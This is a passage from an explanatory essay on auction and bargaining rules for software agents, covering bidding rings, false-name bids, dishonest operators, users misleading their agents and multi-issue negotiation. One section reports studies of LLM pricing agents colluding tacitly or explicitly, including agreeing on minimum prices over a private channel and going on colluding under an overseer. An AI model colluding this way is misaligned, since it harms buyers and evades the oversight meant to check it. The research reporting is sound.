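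Honest bids can also help the seller demand more, as they helped the subcontractor in the earlier builder example. Suppose a seller sees honest bids of 10 and 7 in a second-price auction, then refuses to deliver for less than 9. The winning agent accepts, because a profit of 1 is better than nothing. If it had bid 7.10, it would still have won at 7, and the seller would have seen room to demand only 0.10 more. Honest bidding is therefore no longer a dominant strategy.

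An ascending clock reveals less, since it stops at 7 without showing how much higher the winner would have gone. A buyer who accepts a posted price of 5 reveals only that their value is at least 5. *Conflict with Quitting Rights* examines a related problem in legal disputes, where what one side learns during settlement talks can change what both expect from going to court. It finds that if either side can quit at any stage, no settlement rule that balances its budget can guarantee both sides what they would get in court.

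Participants can also undermine a rule by making the trades it canceled. In the earlier double auction with buyers at 10, 8, 6 and 5 and sellers at 2, 4, 5 and 9, McAfee's rule excludes the buyer at 6 and the seller at 5, who could still trade privately for a gain of 1. But if excluded pairs regularly trade afterwards at the midpoint of their reports, other buyers will want to be excluded. The buyer with a value of 8 earns 2 by bidding honestly. If it bids 5.20 instead, it becomes the excluded buyer, trades with the excluded seller at 5.10 and earns 2.90.

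### When a car auction falls back on haggling

Larsen measured how much a market can lose when an auction's result is only a starting point for bargaining. The study covers about 265,000 attempts to sell used cars at six US auction houses between 2007 and 2010. Each seller set a secret reserve price. If bidding stopped below it, the highest bidder could negotiate with the seller, usually by phone through the auction house. The auction price served as the first offer.

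The reserve was rarely a real commitment. Among cars sold by dealers, sellers who accepted the auction price at their first turn had set reserves averaging $7,132 but took an average of $6,003. The study's figures imply that when sellers made a counteroffer instead, only about 23 per cent of negotiations ended in a deal. Buyers who accepted the first counteroffer paid about $400 more than the auction price. Sellers who made counteroffers may have valued their cars more highly, so the figures don't show how much they lost by holding out.

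To find out whether failed deals were worth making, Larsen estimated buyers' values from the auction prices and sellers' values from their responses to the first offer. A seller who accepts an offer must value the car at that price or less, and one who walks away must value it at that price or more. A seller who makes a counteroffer could value the car above or below the offer, so the method gives a range instead of a single estimate.

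The bargaining lost 17 to 23 per cent of the possible gains for cars sold by dealers, and 12 to 20 per cent for those sold by banks, rental companies and other large sellers. More than half of the failed negotiations involved cars that the buyer valued more than the seller did. If the seller had bargained with a random buyer instead of the highest bidder, the estimated loss for dealers' cars would have been 39 to 45 per cent, so holding an auction first seems to reduce the loss a great deal.

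The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem explains little of this loss. The best voluntary rule without a subsidy would lose only $9 to $59 per negotiation, because most buyers valued the cars more than the sellers did. The table compares average gains per negotiation for dealers' cars.

| Rule | Total gains | Seller's part | Buyer's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual bargaining | $1,993–3,933 | $1,171–3,088 | $822–845 |
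| Best voluntary rule without a subsidy | $2,397–5,029 | $1,844–4,328 | $553–701 |
| Seller makes one final offer | $2,344–4,999 | $1,870–4,349 | $474–649 |
| Buyer makes one final offer | $1,776–4,332 | $360–370 | $1,416–3,962 |

The best rule would be hard to run because the operator would need to know how buyers' and sellers' values are distributed. Letting the seller make a final offer is much simpler and would achieve nearly the same total gain. But this rule would enforce the seller's demand, and buyers would gain less than they did by haggling.

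## Collusion, false identities, dishonest operators and misinstructed agents

Even if every agent enters a second-price auction and accepts the result, honest bidding is sure to be the best policy only if each agent acts alone and under one name, the operator follows its own rules, and users tell their agents the truth.

### Bidding rings

Suppose one user values an item at 10 and another values it at 8. With honest bids in a second-price auction, the first user pays 8 and earns 2. If the second user's agent agrees to bid 0, the first user gets the item for nothing and earns 10. The two users can share the 8 that the seller loses. Economists call such a group a *bidding ring*.

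The second-price rule discourages members of the ring from breaking their agreement. The first agent can still bid 10, so if the second agent breaks its promise and outbids it, the second user pays 10 for something worth 8. In a first-price auction, the first agent has to bid low to gain anything. If it bids 0.01, the second agent can bid 0.02 and take the item for almost nothing.

A ring also brings back haggling, because its members have to divide the gain of 8. If the second agent visibly can't accept less than 7 for staying out, the first user pays it and keeps 3, which is still better than the 2 they would keep without the ring. An agent whose user doesn't want the item at all could claim to value it at 8 and demand the same payment. A reserve price of 6 would cut the ring's gain to 2. An honest outsider who bids 6 would have the same effect, so rings matter most when there are few bidders.

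Agents that learn by trial and error may collude for only a tiny bribe. A losing agent earns 0 from any losing bid, so paying it one cent to bid 0 makes that its best bid. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) proves that second-price auctions are never stable when such agents can pay each other, and that the seller's revenue can fall to zero.

### Collusion among AI agents

AI agents can also keep prices high without payments or an explicit agreement. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) simulated two competing sellers that each used GPT-4 to set prices for 300 periods. The researchers told the agents to pursue long-run profit, didn't mention collusion, and let them communicate only through their prices. The agents still consistently charged more than the competitive price. When the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.2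 in February 2026, the average price was 1.79, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 under a monopoly.

Fear of a price war seems to be one cause of the high prices. When Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, it charged more. Agents told that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales charged less, but still more than the competitive price. An agent told this earned more than a rival that wasn't, so selection on relative profit would favor the undercutting agent, which would benefit buyers.

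Adding sellers doesn't necessarily prevent collusion. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game with three to eight competing agents. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. If a neutral operator set the price, sellers would have no prices to coordinate, but they could still agree not to sell until the operator raised it.

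Collusion can also backfire. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), Agrawal, Teo and colleagues simulated 30 rounds of trading between five sellers, each with a cost of $80, and five buyers, each with a value of $100. Each trade took place at the midpoint of a bid and an ask, so honesty wasn't a dominant strategy. In most versions, sellers could message each other. Some versions added an overseer who read the messages and could restrict them, or a note from the "CEO" threatening to decommission sellers with low profit margins.

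| Version | Average price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and CEO's threat | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, overseer and CEO's threat | $96.16 | $450 |

Sellers that could send messages asked higher prices but earned less in total, though the difference in profit is within the margin of error. The averages suggest that roughly half of the possible trades happened when sellers could not send messages, under a third when they could, and about 15 per cent when the CEO's threat was added. Selection on profit would probably not favor collusion that loses so many sales. The overseer reduced prices when it was the only pressure on sellers, but had almost no effect on those that had received the CEO's threat.

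The auction format can also affect how much agents bid. *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) studied *Q-learning* agents, which keep a running estimate of how much each possible bid earns and usually choose the best one. In each of 1,000 runs, two such agents competed in a million auctions. On a scale where both users value the item at 10, the agents learned to bid close to 10 in second-price auctions but only 2.40 on average in first-price auctions.

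The agents settled on low bids without planning to punish each other for high ones. In a first-price auction, an agent that outbids its rival learns to win by as little as possible, which helps the two return to similar low bids. In a second-price auction, the winner's bid doesn't affect what it pays, so the winner has no such reason to bid lower. Banchio and Skrzypacz found that first-price auctions became competitive when the operator told bidders the lowest bid that would have won.

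These results may not apply to other kinds of agent. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) notes that the comparison between formats relied entirely on Q-learning. After each first-price auction, the GPT-4 agents that Fish and colleagues tested learned the lowest bid that would have won, but some still bid well below their users' values. For an item worth 10, agents earned an average of 1.15 per auction when their instructions mentioned that lower bids mean lower payments, and 0.06 when the instructions mentioned that higher bids win more often.

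Sellers can also collude with a platform without meaning to. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites a study by Affonso in which platforms and sellers separately learned strategies that together exploited the biases of shopping agents, with no agreement between them for an authority to find.

### One user with many identities

A user can get some of the benefits of a ring alone, by bidding under several names. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) gives an example with two items for sale under VCG, which charges each participant the loss it causes the others. One user values each item at 7 and the pair at 14. A rival values the pair at 12 and has no use for a single item.

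Under one name, the user wins both items, pays 12 and earns 2. If it instead bids 7 for one item under one name and 7 for the other under a second name, it still wins both. If either name were absent, the rival would get the pair, worth 12. With both present, the other name gets an item worth 7, so each name appears to reduce the others' value by only 5 and pays that amount. The user pays 10 in total and earns 4.

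A more aggressive version can take the items from someone who values them more. If the user bids 12 under each name, neither name pays anything, because the other name's bid is as much as the rival would have gained. A user who values each item at only 1 could get both for free. The tactic is risky because the user would pay 16 if the rival valued the pair at 20. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) likewise finds that false names can help or hurt the bidder who uses them.

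Yokoo and colleagues proved that when bidders can use false names, no auction for packages of items can both guarantee the best allocation and make a single honest bid every user's best strategy. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* cites a proof that, under reasonable conditions, a rule that removes the incentive to use false names can guarantee at most $2/(m+1)$ of the highest possible total value when $m$ items are for sale. That is two thirds for two items and 18 per cent for ten.

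False identities are less of a risk in simpler sales. In a second-price auction for one item, an extra bid from the same user can only raise the price that user pays. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* proves that false names don't help under VCG if every participant treats the items as substitutes. The same condition prevents VCG's revenue from collapsing in the earlier radio license example.

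False names also affect double auctions. In the earlier example of McAfee's rule, the buyers' values were 10, 8, 6 and 5, and the sellers' costs were 2, 4, 5 and 9. The sellers that traded received 5 each. Suppose the seller with a cost of 2 adds a second ask of 6.99 under another name. The trial price falls from 7 to just under 6, which is acceptable, so three pairs trade at that price. The seller receives almost 1 more and never has to supply anything under the false name.

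Yokoo and colleagues used a spare email address as their example of a false identity. Software agents make the problem worse because a user can cheaply run thousands of copies, each with its own account, trading history and bidding style. A returning buyer could refuse a posted price through some copies to push it down, then buy through another. Setting each account's price from other accounts' data wouldn't prevent this.

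The operator can require proof of which person or firm each agent represents, as Home Depot plans to do. The proof has to identify the user, since one user can own many accounts. The operator can keep these identities from other bidders, so a stubborn agent can't use its reputation to scare them away.

### Operators that break their own rules

In a sealed-bid second-price auction, the operator can cheat by inventing a bid. Suppose the two highest bids are $100 and $60. If the operator claims someone bid $99, the winner pays $99 instead of $60 and can't tell that the bid was fake. A bidder who expects this should bid less than the item is worth to them, so bidding honestly is no longer the best strategy.

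Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, call an auction *credible* if the operator does at least as well by following the rules as by cheating in any way that no single bidder could detect. They considered auctions that maximize the seller's expected revenue, where bidders' values are independent and follow the same distribution, and only the winner pays. Such an auction can have any two of three desirable properties, but never all three:

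| Auction | Static (one sealed bid each) | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

A first-price auction is credible because the winner knows what it bid and therefore what it should pay. An ascending auction is credible because faking competition would lower the operator's expected revenue. Suppose values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, the reserve price is 5, and the second-to-last bidder quits at 7. If the operator pretended that this bidder was still competing until the price reached 8, the remaining bidder would have a two-in-three chance of staying in, so expected revenue would fall from 7 to 5.33.

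The reserve price is important to this result. Without it, if a rival quit at 2, the operator could raise its expected revenue from 2 to 3.13 by inventing bids up to 5. With the reserve, the operator openly sets the minimum price that it would otherwise have an incentive to fake.

Operators of other strategy-proof rules can cheat too. A broker that promises a posted price of 5 could tell the buyer it is 6 and the seller it is 4, then keep the difference. Publishing the price would prevent this. Under McAfee's rule, the operator earns money only when it cancels a trade. When the fourth seller's cost was 6 in the earlier example, the operator kept nothing, but it could have kept 2 by pretending the seller had asked for 9.

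Online advertising exchanges are a real example. Akbarpour and Li quote a 2017 article in the trade publication Digiday, which reported that some sellers of ad space in second-price auctions raised their minimum prices after seeing the bids. Neither the advertiser nor the website had enough data to detect this on its own. According to Banchio and Skrzypacz, Google switched its Ad Manager auctions from second-price to first-price in 2019 and began telling buyers the minimum bid that would have won.

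The switch fits the theory of credible auctions, but that doesn't prove distrust caused it. *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2022) suggests another possible reason for a similar change at Google's AdSense. Many advertisers use software that buys as much as it can while meeting a target return on spending. When bidders use such software, even finding an approximate equilibrium of many simultaneous second-price auctions can be computationally intractable, a problem that first-price auctions generally avoid.

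Cryptography can make some sealed-bid auctions credible without giving up strategy-proofness. *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (Ferreira and Weinberg, 2020) proposes a two-round auction. Bidders first submit encrypted commitments that fix their bids, then reveal the bids in the second round. This prevents the operator from seeing a bid of $100 and inventing one of $99. The operator could still plant many false bids in advance and reveal only the useful ones, so the design also needs a penalty for not revealing a bid.

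The guarantee depends on how bidders' values are distributed, and Ferreira and Weinberg proved that their auction isn't credible for some of the distributions that auction theorists normally consider. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) describes later work that extends the guarantee to any public broadcast channel and to some sales with several winners. That work also proves that the design isn't credible for more complicated combinations of winners, so it doesn't solve the problem for package auctions in general.

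### Users who mislead their own agents

A user can make an agent stubborn by giving it a false figure. In the opening haggle, the seller could tell its agent that the item costs 8 to supply. The agent would then refuse any offer below 8 without bluffing, and an operator that inspected it would find it honestly following its instructions.

Strategy-proof rules don't always remove a user's incentive to lie to their own agent. In the earlier example from Kolumbus and Nisan, a user who valued an item at 0.4 gained in repeated second-price auctions by telling a learning agent that the value was 1. This let the agent beat a rival with a value of 0.5. In a first-price auction, the same lie would cost the user money.

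Both agents in this example minimize *regret*, the difference between what the best fixed bid would have earned in hindsight and what the agent actually earned. After $T$ auctions, the regret of agent $i$ is

$$R_T = \max_b \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_i(b, b_{-i}^t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_i(b_i^t, b_{-i}^t),$$

where $b_i^t$ is its bid in auction $t$, $b_{-i}^t$ is the other agents' bids and $u_i$ is its profit. An agent is regret-minimizing if its average regret, $R_T/T$, approaches zero over time.

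In the second-price auction, the losing agent has no regret, so it has no incentive to raise its bids to 0.5. In the first-price auction, whenever the winning agent bids below 0.5, the losing agent could have profited by slightly outbidding it. The losing agent's bids therefore rise towards 0.5, and the winning agent learns to bid just enough to beat them.

The winner of the first-price auction therefore pays about 0.5, the loser's reported value. The user who values the item at 0.4 would lose 0.1 per auction by claiming a value of 1. A user whose value really is 1 would still pay 0.5 after claiming 0.6, and would lose a profitable item after claiming 0.4. Users thus face the same incentives as bidders in an ordinary second-price auction, so they do best by telling their agents the truth. This reverses the usual ranking, because with these agents, of the two auctions, only the first-price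 one gives users a reason to be honest.

Kolumbus and Nisan proved the first-price result for two agents whose users' values never change. The agents must be *mean-based*, meaning they rarely choose bids that have performed clearly worse than others, and their pattern of bids must settle down. A language model that bids the value it receives doesn't learn in this way, so the usual ranking still applies to it.

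Agents that minimize regret can still keep prices below the competitive level. Suppose two users both value an item at 10, and their agents always make equal bids, cycling through 0, 4.60, 6.40 and 7.30. If each agent wins half the time, each user earns an average of 2.71 per auction. No fixed bid against the other agent's cycle would have earned more than 2.70, so neither agent has any regret, but the seller receives an average of about 4.58 instead of the competitive price of 10.

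First-price rules can also reward false instructions when there is more than one item. Kolumbus and Nisan studied an auction for two advertising slots, where the lower slot gets half as many clicks. Suppose both users value the top slot at 10 and the lower one at 5. If they tell their agents the truth, each earns about 5.2. In the equilibrium between the users, one exaggerates as much as possible and earns about 8.3, while the other understates its value and earns 5. If both exaggerate, both lose money. Each user therefore wants to be the one who exaggerates, as in the opening haggle.

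*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) shows that the problem extends beyond auctions. In a scaled-up version of one of its examples, two firms each have a cost of 5 per unit, and the market price is 10 minus their combined output. If both firms tell their learning agents the truth, each earns 2.78. If one claims a cost of 3.75, its agent produces more, the rival's agent cuts back, and its profit rises to 3.13. If each firm chooses the best false figure given the other's claim, both claim a cost of 4 and each earns 2. As with the overconfident sellers in the earlier selection model, a distortion that benefits a firm acting alone leaves both worse off when both adopt it.

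Aggarwal and colleagues later showed that the losing agent does learn to bid honestly in a second-price auction if it learns faster than the winning agent. An operator usually can't control how fast its customers' agents learn, so the random sales described earlier are a more practical way to restore honest bidding.

First-price auctions can lose their advantage when users' values change. *Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions* (2024) shows that users may then gain by misleading mean-based agents, because these agents don't apply what they learn at one value to other values. The paper presents an algorithm that does, and proves that its users have no reason to lie to it. Developers might solve part of the problem by changing the agent instead of the auction.

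*Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (2023) finds that advertisers can gain by misreporting the budget or target cost set in their bidding software, in both first-price and second-price auctions. This incentive is weak when competition for every ad is intense.

Limits on what agents may do can also give users a reason to lie to their agents. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) proves that no such limit can be binding, preserve all of an agent's capabilities and keep users honest at the same time. Suppose a developer forbids an agent to spend more than 80 per cent of the value its user reports. A user who values an item at 10 and faces a price of 9 can still get it by reporting 12, which raises the limit from 8 to 9.6. A fixed cap of 8 would remove that incentive, but then the agent could not buy the item.

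## Negotiations over several issues at once

Most of the mechanisms described so far set one price or assign one item to each participant. A contract usually covers several terms, such as price, delivery and warranty, and the two sides care about them to different degrees. These differences make good deals possible, because each side can give way on what matters less to it. A rule can find such deals only with information about how each side weighs the terms, so an agent may gain by misstating its user's priorities.

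### The Adjusted Winner rule

Suppose two firms are ending a joint project and have to divide its computing time (issue A) and its storage space (issue B). Both can be split in any proportion. Out of 100 points, the firm behind agent 1 gives 60 to A and 40 to B, while the firm behind agent 2 gives 40 to A and 60 to B. A firm that gets a third of A receives a third of its points for A.

Steven Brams and Alan Taylor proposed the *Adjusted Winner* rule for problems of this kind. It has two steps:

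1. Each issue goes to the agent that reports more points for it.
2. If one agent then has more points than the other, by their own reports, it hands over part of what it won until the totals are equal. It starts with the issue on which the two reports are closest in ratio.

If both agents are honest, agent 1 gets A and agent 2 gets B. Each has 60 points, so there is nothing to adjust, and no other division would give both of them more. *The Adjusted Winner Procedure* (Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015) reports that people have used the rule in divorce settlements, and that New York University patented it and licensed it to a law firm.

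Now suppose agent 1 knows agent 2's weights and reports 41/59 instead of 60/40. It still wins A, but seems to have only 41 points to agent 2's 60. Agent 2 has to hand over a share $t$ of B such that

$$41 + 59t = 60(1-t),$$

which is about 16 per cent. By their true weights, agent 1 ends up with 66.4 points and agent 2 with 50.4. If agent 2 tells the mirror-image lie and reports 59/41, the rule gives A to agent 2 and B to agent 1. Each gets the issue it cares about less, worth 40.

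| Agent's report | Other agent is honest | Other agent lies |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 60 | 50.4 |
| Lie | 66.4 | 40 |

As with stubbornness in the opening haggle, lying raises an agent's score against an honest agent and lowers it against another liar. Under the replicator dynamics, a mixed population settles at 38 per cent liars, with an average of 56.4 points. Lying is safer for an agent that is visibly committed to it. If agent 2 can see that agent 1 can only report 41/59, agent 2 would get 40 points by lying in return, and no report would get it more than 50.9.

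Under Adjusted Winner, an honest agent always gets at least half of its points, whatever the other agent reports. That is better than the fifth of the surplus that flexible agents got in the haggle when they met a stubborn one. Aziz and colleagues also studied agents that know each other's weights and respond to them. With the usual ways of breaking ties, there may be no exact equilibrium, because a liar can keep gaining by moving its report slightly closer to the other agent's. If one agent may break ties in its own favor, equilibria exist, and the two agents' combined points are at least three quarters of what they would have gotten by being honest.

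### When preventing lies costs more than the lies

The simplest strategy-proof rule ignores the reports and splits every issue in half, so each agent gets 50 points. Agents gain nothing by lying, but they are worse off than in the population where 38 per cent of them lie. The rule lowers their average score by 10 points, compared with 3.6 points for lying.

The average of 56.4 assumes that agents choose between only two reports, and other lies could lower it. But the average can't settle below 50 while some agents are honest, because honest agents would then earn more than the average and spread. So in this model, Adjusted Winner with some agents lying does at least as well in the long run as splitting everything in half.

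The liars also need to know each other's weights. If agent 2's true weights were 45/55, agent 1 would lose A to agent 2 by reporting 41/59, and would end up with 35 points instead of the 57 it would get by being honest. Uncertainty like this should discourage lying, which strengthens the case for Adjusted Winner. But the 56.4 doesn't account for the effort agents might put into discovering each other's weights, which would be pointless if everything were split in half.

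More importantly, better strategy-proof rules exist. Cheung (2016), in *Better Strategyproof Mechanisms without Payments or Prior*, designed one for two agents dividing two items without money. It gives a larger share of each item to the agent that reports a higher weight for it, but the share grows only gradually with the reported weight. If agent 1 overstates its weight for A by one point, it gains about 0.42 per cent of A and loses about 0.63 per cent of B. At its true weights, the gain and the loss are each worth 0.25 points, so the agent gains nothing by lying.

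With honest reports, this rule gives agent 1 about 58 per cent of A and 42 per cent of B, worth 51.7 points, and agent 2's share is worth the same. The rule always achieves at least five sixths of the highest possible total, while an even split guarantees only half. Cheung's computer search found that no strategy-proof rule that hands out everything can guarantee noticeably more than five sixths. Even so, the 51.7 points each agent gets here is less than 56.4.

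### Why strategy-proof rules miss good trades

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that honesty is very hard to secure without payments. Their theorem covers rules that choose one outcome without randomness, when participants may rank the outcomes in any order. If at least three outcomes can occur, a strategy-proof rule must be *dictatorial*, meaning that it always chooses the favorite of one particular participant. With only two outcomes, a strategy-proof rule need not be dictatorial. For example, an operator could propose one package and adopt it only if both sides accept.

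The theorem doesn't directly apply to the two firms because they can't have just any ranking: each always prefers more of both issues. But *Strategy proofness and Pareto efficiency in quasilinear exchange economies* (Goswami, Mitra and Sen, 2014) describes a result by James Schummer that covers two agents whose points add up as they do here. A rule is *efficient* if it never chooses a division that could be improved for one agent without harming the other. Any rule that is both efficient and strategy-proof always gives everything to the same agent, so one firm gets 100 points and the other gets 0. Tossing a coin to choose the winner would give each firm an average of 50 points, the same as splitting in half.

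Leonid Hurwicz showed in 1972 that in a market where two people exchange two goods, no rule can be strategy-proof, efficient and voluntary all at once. To see why in the example, suppose each firm already owns half of A and half of B, and can keep them, worth 50 points, by refusing to trade. No division gives both firms more than 60, so at least one of them, say agent 1, must get 60 or less by being honest.

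If agent 1 reports 41/59 instead, a voluntary rule must give it a bundle worth at least 50 by that report. An efficient rule must give it all of A before any of B, because its reported weights still favor A more than agent 2's do. A is worth only 41 by that report, so agent 1 must also get at least 9/59 of B. By its true weights, that bundle is worth at least 66.1. So agent 1 gains by lying under any efficient and voluntary rule that would give it 60 or less for reporting honestly. If agent 2 would get 60 or less, it gains from the mirror-image lie.

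### Swapping at a fixed ratio

A strategy-proof rule can still allow some trade if it doesn't have to be efficient. *Strategy-Proof Exchange* (Jackson and Barbera, 1995) shows that the strategy-proof rules for exchanging goods all amount to trading at a limited number of ratios set in advance. This is the barter version of Hagerty and Rogerson's result about posted prices.

Suppose the two firms each start with half of both issues, and the operator lets them swap A for B at one to one. Agent 1 wants more A and agent 2 wants more B, so they trade until agent 1 has all of A and agent 2 has all of B, and each gets 60 points. Neither agent can gain by lying, because its report affects only whether and how much it trades, not the ratio. In this case, a strategy-proof rule does as well as Adjusted Winner does with honest reports.

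The rule worked because a one-to-one swap happened to suit both firms. If agent 2's weights were 80/20, both agents would want to swap B for A, so they would not trade. The table shows the average points per agent in the two cases. The liars know the other agent's weights and report weights within one point of them. In the second case, each agent is equally likely to represent either firm, and liars settle at 48 per cent of the population.

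| Rule | Weights 60/40 and 40/60 | Weights 60/40 and 80/20 |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted Winner, everyone honest | 60 | 57.1 |
| Adjusted Winner after selection | 56.4 | 53.9 |
| Swap at one to one | 60 | 50 |
| Cheung's rule | 51.7 | 54.2 |
| Split in half | 50 | 50 |

In both cases, at least one strategy-proof rule beats Adjusted Winner after selection, but not the same one each time. A ratio of two units of B for one of A would have done even better in the second case, giving 55 points to agent 1 and 60 to agent 2. As with a posted price, the operator needs to know roughly what firms like these tend to want.

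Jackson and Barbera found that the number of possible ratios can grow only in proportion to the number of agents, and that the rules remain inefficient no matter how large the economy gets. Tierney (2021), in *Simple Social Choice Rules for Exchange*, derived a similar class of rules by requiring that agents send only simple messages and that the rule treat them alike.

Fixed money prices don't solve the problem either. *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices* considers a buyer and a seller who can trade several kinds of goods, each at a price that neither of them sets. No strategy-proof rule can guarantee more than half of the possible gains with two kinds of goods, or more than a tenth with ten.

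### Adding payments

Payments make more rules strategy-proof, but fewer than one might hope. Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 what these rules look like when there are at least three outcomes, any of them can occur, and a participant's value for each one could be any number. Write $v_i(a)$ for participant $i$'s value for outcome $a$. As *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality* (2010) states the result, a strategy-proof rule must choose the outcome with the highest

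$$\sum_i \lambda_i v_i(a) + \kappa(a),$$

where the weights $\lambda_i$ are at least 0 and not all 0, and $\kappa(a)$ is a fixed bonus for outcome $a$. The designer chooses the weights and bonuses before seeing any reports.

VCG is the case with equal weights and no bonuses. In the original example, VCG gives A to agent 1 and B to agent 2, for a total of 120. If agent 1's values counted double, agent 1 would get both issues. With equal weights, a bonus of 30 for splitting everything in half would raise that outcome's score from 100 to 130, so the rule would choose it.

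Suppose each point is worth a dollar. Under VCG, agent 1 pays \$40, because agent 2 gets \$60 of value instead of the \$100 it would get from having both issues. Agent 2 also pays \$40. Each agent gains \$20, and the operator collects \$80. The operator could promise every agent a fixed refund of \$40, which would bring each agent's gain back to \$60 and leave the operator with nothing. But two agents that both weighed the issues 50/50 would pay \$50 each and get \$40 back. Each would end up with \$40, less than the \$50 it would get from half of the total value. A refund of \$50 would prevent such losses, but in the original example it would leave the operator \$20 short.

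Some simpler problems fall outside Roberts' theorem. The sale of a single item has only two outcomes, so a posted price can be strategy-proof without maximizing any such sum. The two firms' points always add up to 100, so swapping at a fixed ratio can also be strategy-proof. But the theorem applies to a contract whose terms interact so freely that a package could have any value. *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (2018) extends it to some cases in which the importance of money depends on the outcome, if participation is voluntary and the operator pays no subsidy.

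If honesty only has to be best on average, the result depends partly on who owns what. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading*, consider two agents, two different assets and payments between the agents. They ask when a voluntary rule without a subsidy can always put the assets where they are worth most:

| | Assets are worth more together | Assets are worth less together |
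|---|---|---|
| One agent owns both | Impossible | Possible |
| Each agent owns one | Possible | Impossible |

Suppose one firm owns a dataset and another owns the only model that can use it. Each would pay more to complete the pair than the other would have to be paid to give up its half, which leaves enough surplus to reward both for being honest. The other favorable case requires an owner who may be better off with one asset than with both, for example because a patent costs more to maintain than the value it adds.

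### Terms with an ideal value

Strategy-proof rules work well for a single term if both sides have single-peaked preferences, like those for time slots in the earlier swaps. Suppose a buyer wants delivery on day 3 and a seller wants it on day 12. The operator announces day 7 as the default, then chooses the median of the default and the two reported ideal days, which is day 7. If the buyer claims to want day 1, the result doesn't change. If it claims day 9, delivery moves to day 9, which is worse for it. Day 7 is also efficient, because any other day would be worse for one side.

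The *uniform rule* does the same for dividing a single resource. Suppose two firms share 10 hours of a technician's time, and their ideal amounts are 3 and 9 hours. The rule sets a common cap of 7 hours, which uses up all 10 by giving the firms 3 and 7. The second firm can't raise its share by asking for more than 9. If the ideal amounts add up to less than 10, the rule sets a common minimum instead. According to *Pareto-undominated strategy-proof rules in economies with multidimensional single-peaked preferences* (Bonifacio, 2025), the uniform rule is the only strategy-proof and efficient rule that treats agents with the same preferences equally.

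These guarantees don't carry over when there are several terms. Suppose the buyer and seller also disagree about the warranty. The buyer wants 24 months, the seller wants none, and the default is 12. Choosing the middle value for each term gives delivery on day 7 with a 12-month warranty. If the buyer cares mostly about delivery and the seller mostly about the warranty, both would prefer delivery on day 3 with no warranty. The rule can't select that deal because agents report only what they want on each term, not how much each term matters to them. If they also reported their priorities and the rule made trades across terms accordingly, agents could gain by misreporting those priorities, as they can under Adjusted Winner.

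Bonifacio cites a 2002 proof by Pablo Amorós that when two agents divide several goods and have single-peaked preferences for each, only a dictatorial rule can be both strategy-proof and efficient. The uniform rule is still strategy-proof when applied to each good separately. In the two-firm example, each firm wants all of A and all of B, so this rule splits both in half and gives each firm 50 points.

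Bonifacio also shows that no other strategy-proof rule based only on agents' ideal amounts can make some agents better off without ever making others worse off. One-to-one swapping improves on the half split because it also depends on which issue matters more to each agent.

There may be other exceptions. *Strategy-Proof Multi-Issue Mediation*, inspired by online services for settling disputes, shows that a mediator's rule can be strategy-proof, efficient and voluntary exactly when the parties' preferences satisfy a *quid pro quo* condition. This condition concerns how the parties rank compromises.

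### Misreporting under the Nash bargaining solution

A mediator could also use the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. If both agents report honestly, this also gives A to agent 1 and B to agent 2. Economists have studied in detail how people would lie to such a mediator.

The simplest case has a single resource to divide. Everyone knows that both sides want more of it, but each side can lie about how quickly extra units lose value. Suppose there are 100 units. Agent 1 reports that its value grows in proportion to its share $x$, while agent 2 truthfully reports that its value grows with the square root of its own share. The mediator maximizes $x\sqrt{100-x}$, giving agent 1 about 67 units and agent 2 about 33. If agent 2 had also claimed proportional growth, it would have received 50.

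Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian showed in 1979 that this lie is a dominant strategy. In *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (2002), Kıbrıs explains that each side does best to report the straightest value curve consistent with its preferences, and that both then get half. The mediator's rule isn't strategy-proof, but it produces the same outcome as a rule that always splits in half. Selection would favor agents that lie, and the only harm would be that their lies hide how much users value extra units.

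With two or more issues, agents can also lie about which one they prefer, and no strategy is dominant any longer. In *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, Sobel (1981) still found some equilibria with attractive outcomes. The equilibrium outcomes include every division that would arise if the two sides had equal budgets and bought what they wanted at market-clearing prices, with neither able to buy more than exists.

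In the example, suppose both agents falsely report weights of 50/50. Any division that gives each agent 50 points is equally good according to these reports, so the mediator lets the agents propose how to break the tie. Both propose A for agent 1 and B for agent 2, and each gets 60 true points. Neither can gain by reporting something else, because the other's report entitles it to half of the combined total at equal prices.

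Both agents could instead report 40/60, agent 2's true weights. Agent 1 would then get all of A and a sixth of B, worth 66.7 points, and agent 2 would get 50. This is also an equilibrium, and so is its mirror image, in which agent 2 gets 66.7. An agent that is visibly committed to the report that suits it best has an advantage in determining which equilibrium they reach. Stubbornness can therefore help an agent even though the mediator has replaced the haggling.

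### Matching shoppers with products

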